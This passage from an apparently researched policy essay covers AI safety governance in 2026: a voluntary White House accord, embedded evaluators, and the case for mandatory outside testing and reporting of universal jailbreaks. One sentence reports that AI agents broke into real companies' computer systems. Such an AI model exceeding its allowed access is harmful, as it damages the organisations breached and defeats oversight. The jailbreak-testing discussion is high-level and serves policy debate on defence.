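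All of these deadlines depend on the company finding out. Under zero data retention, it might have no way to connect an attack with its model unless the police found the conversation on the attacker's computer.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and the president called the approach "self-policing".

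Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page accord with four layers. Each company will have internal controls to monitor its models during training and deployment, in areas that include biosecurity, and an internal team to check that the controls work and fix any problems. The companies also agreed to hire an external auditor and to have a board committee review compliance.

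On 3 December, officials met the companies and set dates for this work, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place for those controls |
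| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

By early December, none of the deadlines in the companies' timetable had passed. If the companies meet them, they will have outside auditors a year before Illinois requires it. The accord's audits could also be broader than the Illinois audits, because its auditors are supposed to monitor the safety of the models, while the Illinois auditors check compliance with the law.

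The White House statement, as CNA quotes it, doesn't mention publishing the auditors' findings or having the auditors attack the safeguards. Its description of the internal controls emphasises models that get into computer systems unexpectedly. That emphasis is understandable after AI agents broke into real companies over the summer, but it has little to do with whether a chatbot will help someone make a weapon.

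The accord also includes no penalty for a company that ignores it. The government can still pressure a developer by other means, as it did in June when an export-control directive led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. A separate federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Also in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit the company to embedded third-party evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same.

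Embedded evaluators could catch changes that a developer makes between yearly audits. For example, an evaluator who works alongside the safeguards team would have a good chance of noticing if the developer changed a classifier's threshold the week after an audit. Embedded evaluators could also watch the company handle a jailbreak from the first report to the final retest, and measure how long each step took.

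It isn't clear how far either company had got by December. The evaluators' usefulness will depend on whether they can examine safeguards on released models as well as new models in training, and whether they can publish criticism the company dislikes. Evaluators who depend on the company's goodwill for a desk and a login may hesitate to publish such criticism, even if the contract allows it.

### Should the law require testing?

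The simplest argument for mandatory testing is that voluntary reporting is uneven. California's legislators found that the major developers already published safety frameworks, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that the laws before Illinois's mostly rely on documents developers write about themselves. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the Illinois House, compared AI with cars, electricity and air travel. He told the Daily Herald that governments neither banned these technologies nor left them alone, but built safeguards so that people could trust them.

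Competition is a stronger argument for legal requirements. Anthropic relaxed its 30-day storage rule after business customers objected and competitors didn't adopt the same rule. If the law had required every developer to keep the same records, customers would have had no reason to leave Anthropic over the rule. Likewise, if the law required every developer to undergo outside testing that delays a release by a month, customers would have no reason to leave any one developer over the delay.

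The Trump administration, by contrast, prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. The vice president praised this approach at the signing of the accord, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Levi and colleagues warn of an emerging patchwork of state laws, but so far the laws are fairly similar. California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and Illinois copied most of both requirements. A company that reports every incident to all three states within 72 hours would meet all three deadlines. The one large difference is that Illinois also requires an audit. Audits would become a real burden if ten more states each required its own.

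A more serious objection is that nobody knows how to write a good test into law. If a law required testers to spend 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a developer could pass by hiring poor testers. If the law also specified the testers' skill, developers would struggle to find enough people who understand both biology and jailbreaking. The European code's exception for developers who can't find a qualified evaluator suggests its drafters expected this shortage. A test that counted only dangerous answers would also reward a developer for blocking biology altogether, as Fable 5's first classifier nearly did. It therefore seems wiser to require access for independent testers and publication of their hours, attempts and results, along with the rate of wrongful blocks, than to set a passing score.

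Outside testing creates some risk itself, because it gives more people access to working jailbreaks and models without safeguards. Rules like Illinois's on reviewing material at the developer's premises reduce that risk but slow testers down.

Mandatory testing would also miss some developers, because the state laws don't cover models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. California's legislators acknowledge that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future. Testing after release would do little about open-weight models either.

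A duty to report universal jailbreaks confidentially, even when they have harmed no one, would cost much less than mandatory testing and would close the gap in the worked example. The main objection is that it could punish developers for looking for jailbreaks, since a company that runs no bounty has nothing to report. The Commission has tried to ease a similar fear about reporting serious incidents by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, although act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that this principle has yet to prove itself in practice. A legislature could address the problem more directly by requiring developers to search for jailbreaks as well as report them.

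New York may be able to require reports of universal jailbreaks without a new law, because the RAISE Act lets the state's new office consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. But the Act's exemption from public-records requests covers only reports of critical safety incidents and of risks from internal use. If a jailbreak had harmed nobody, the office might have to release the report to anyone who asked, unless another exemption applied.
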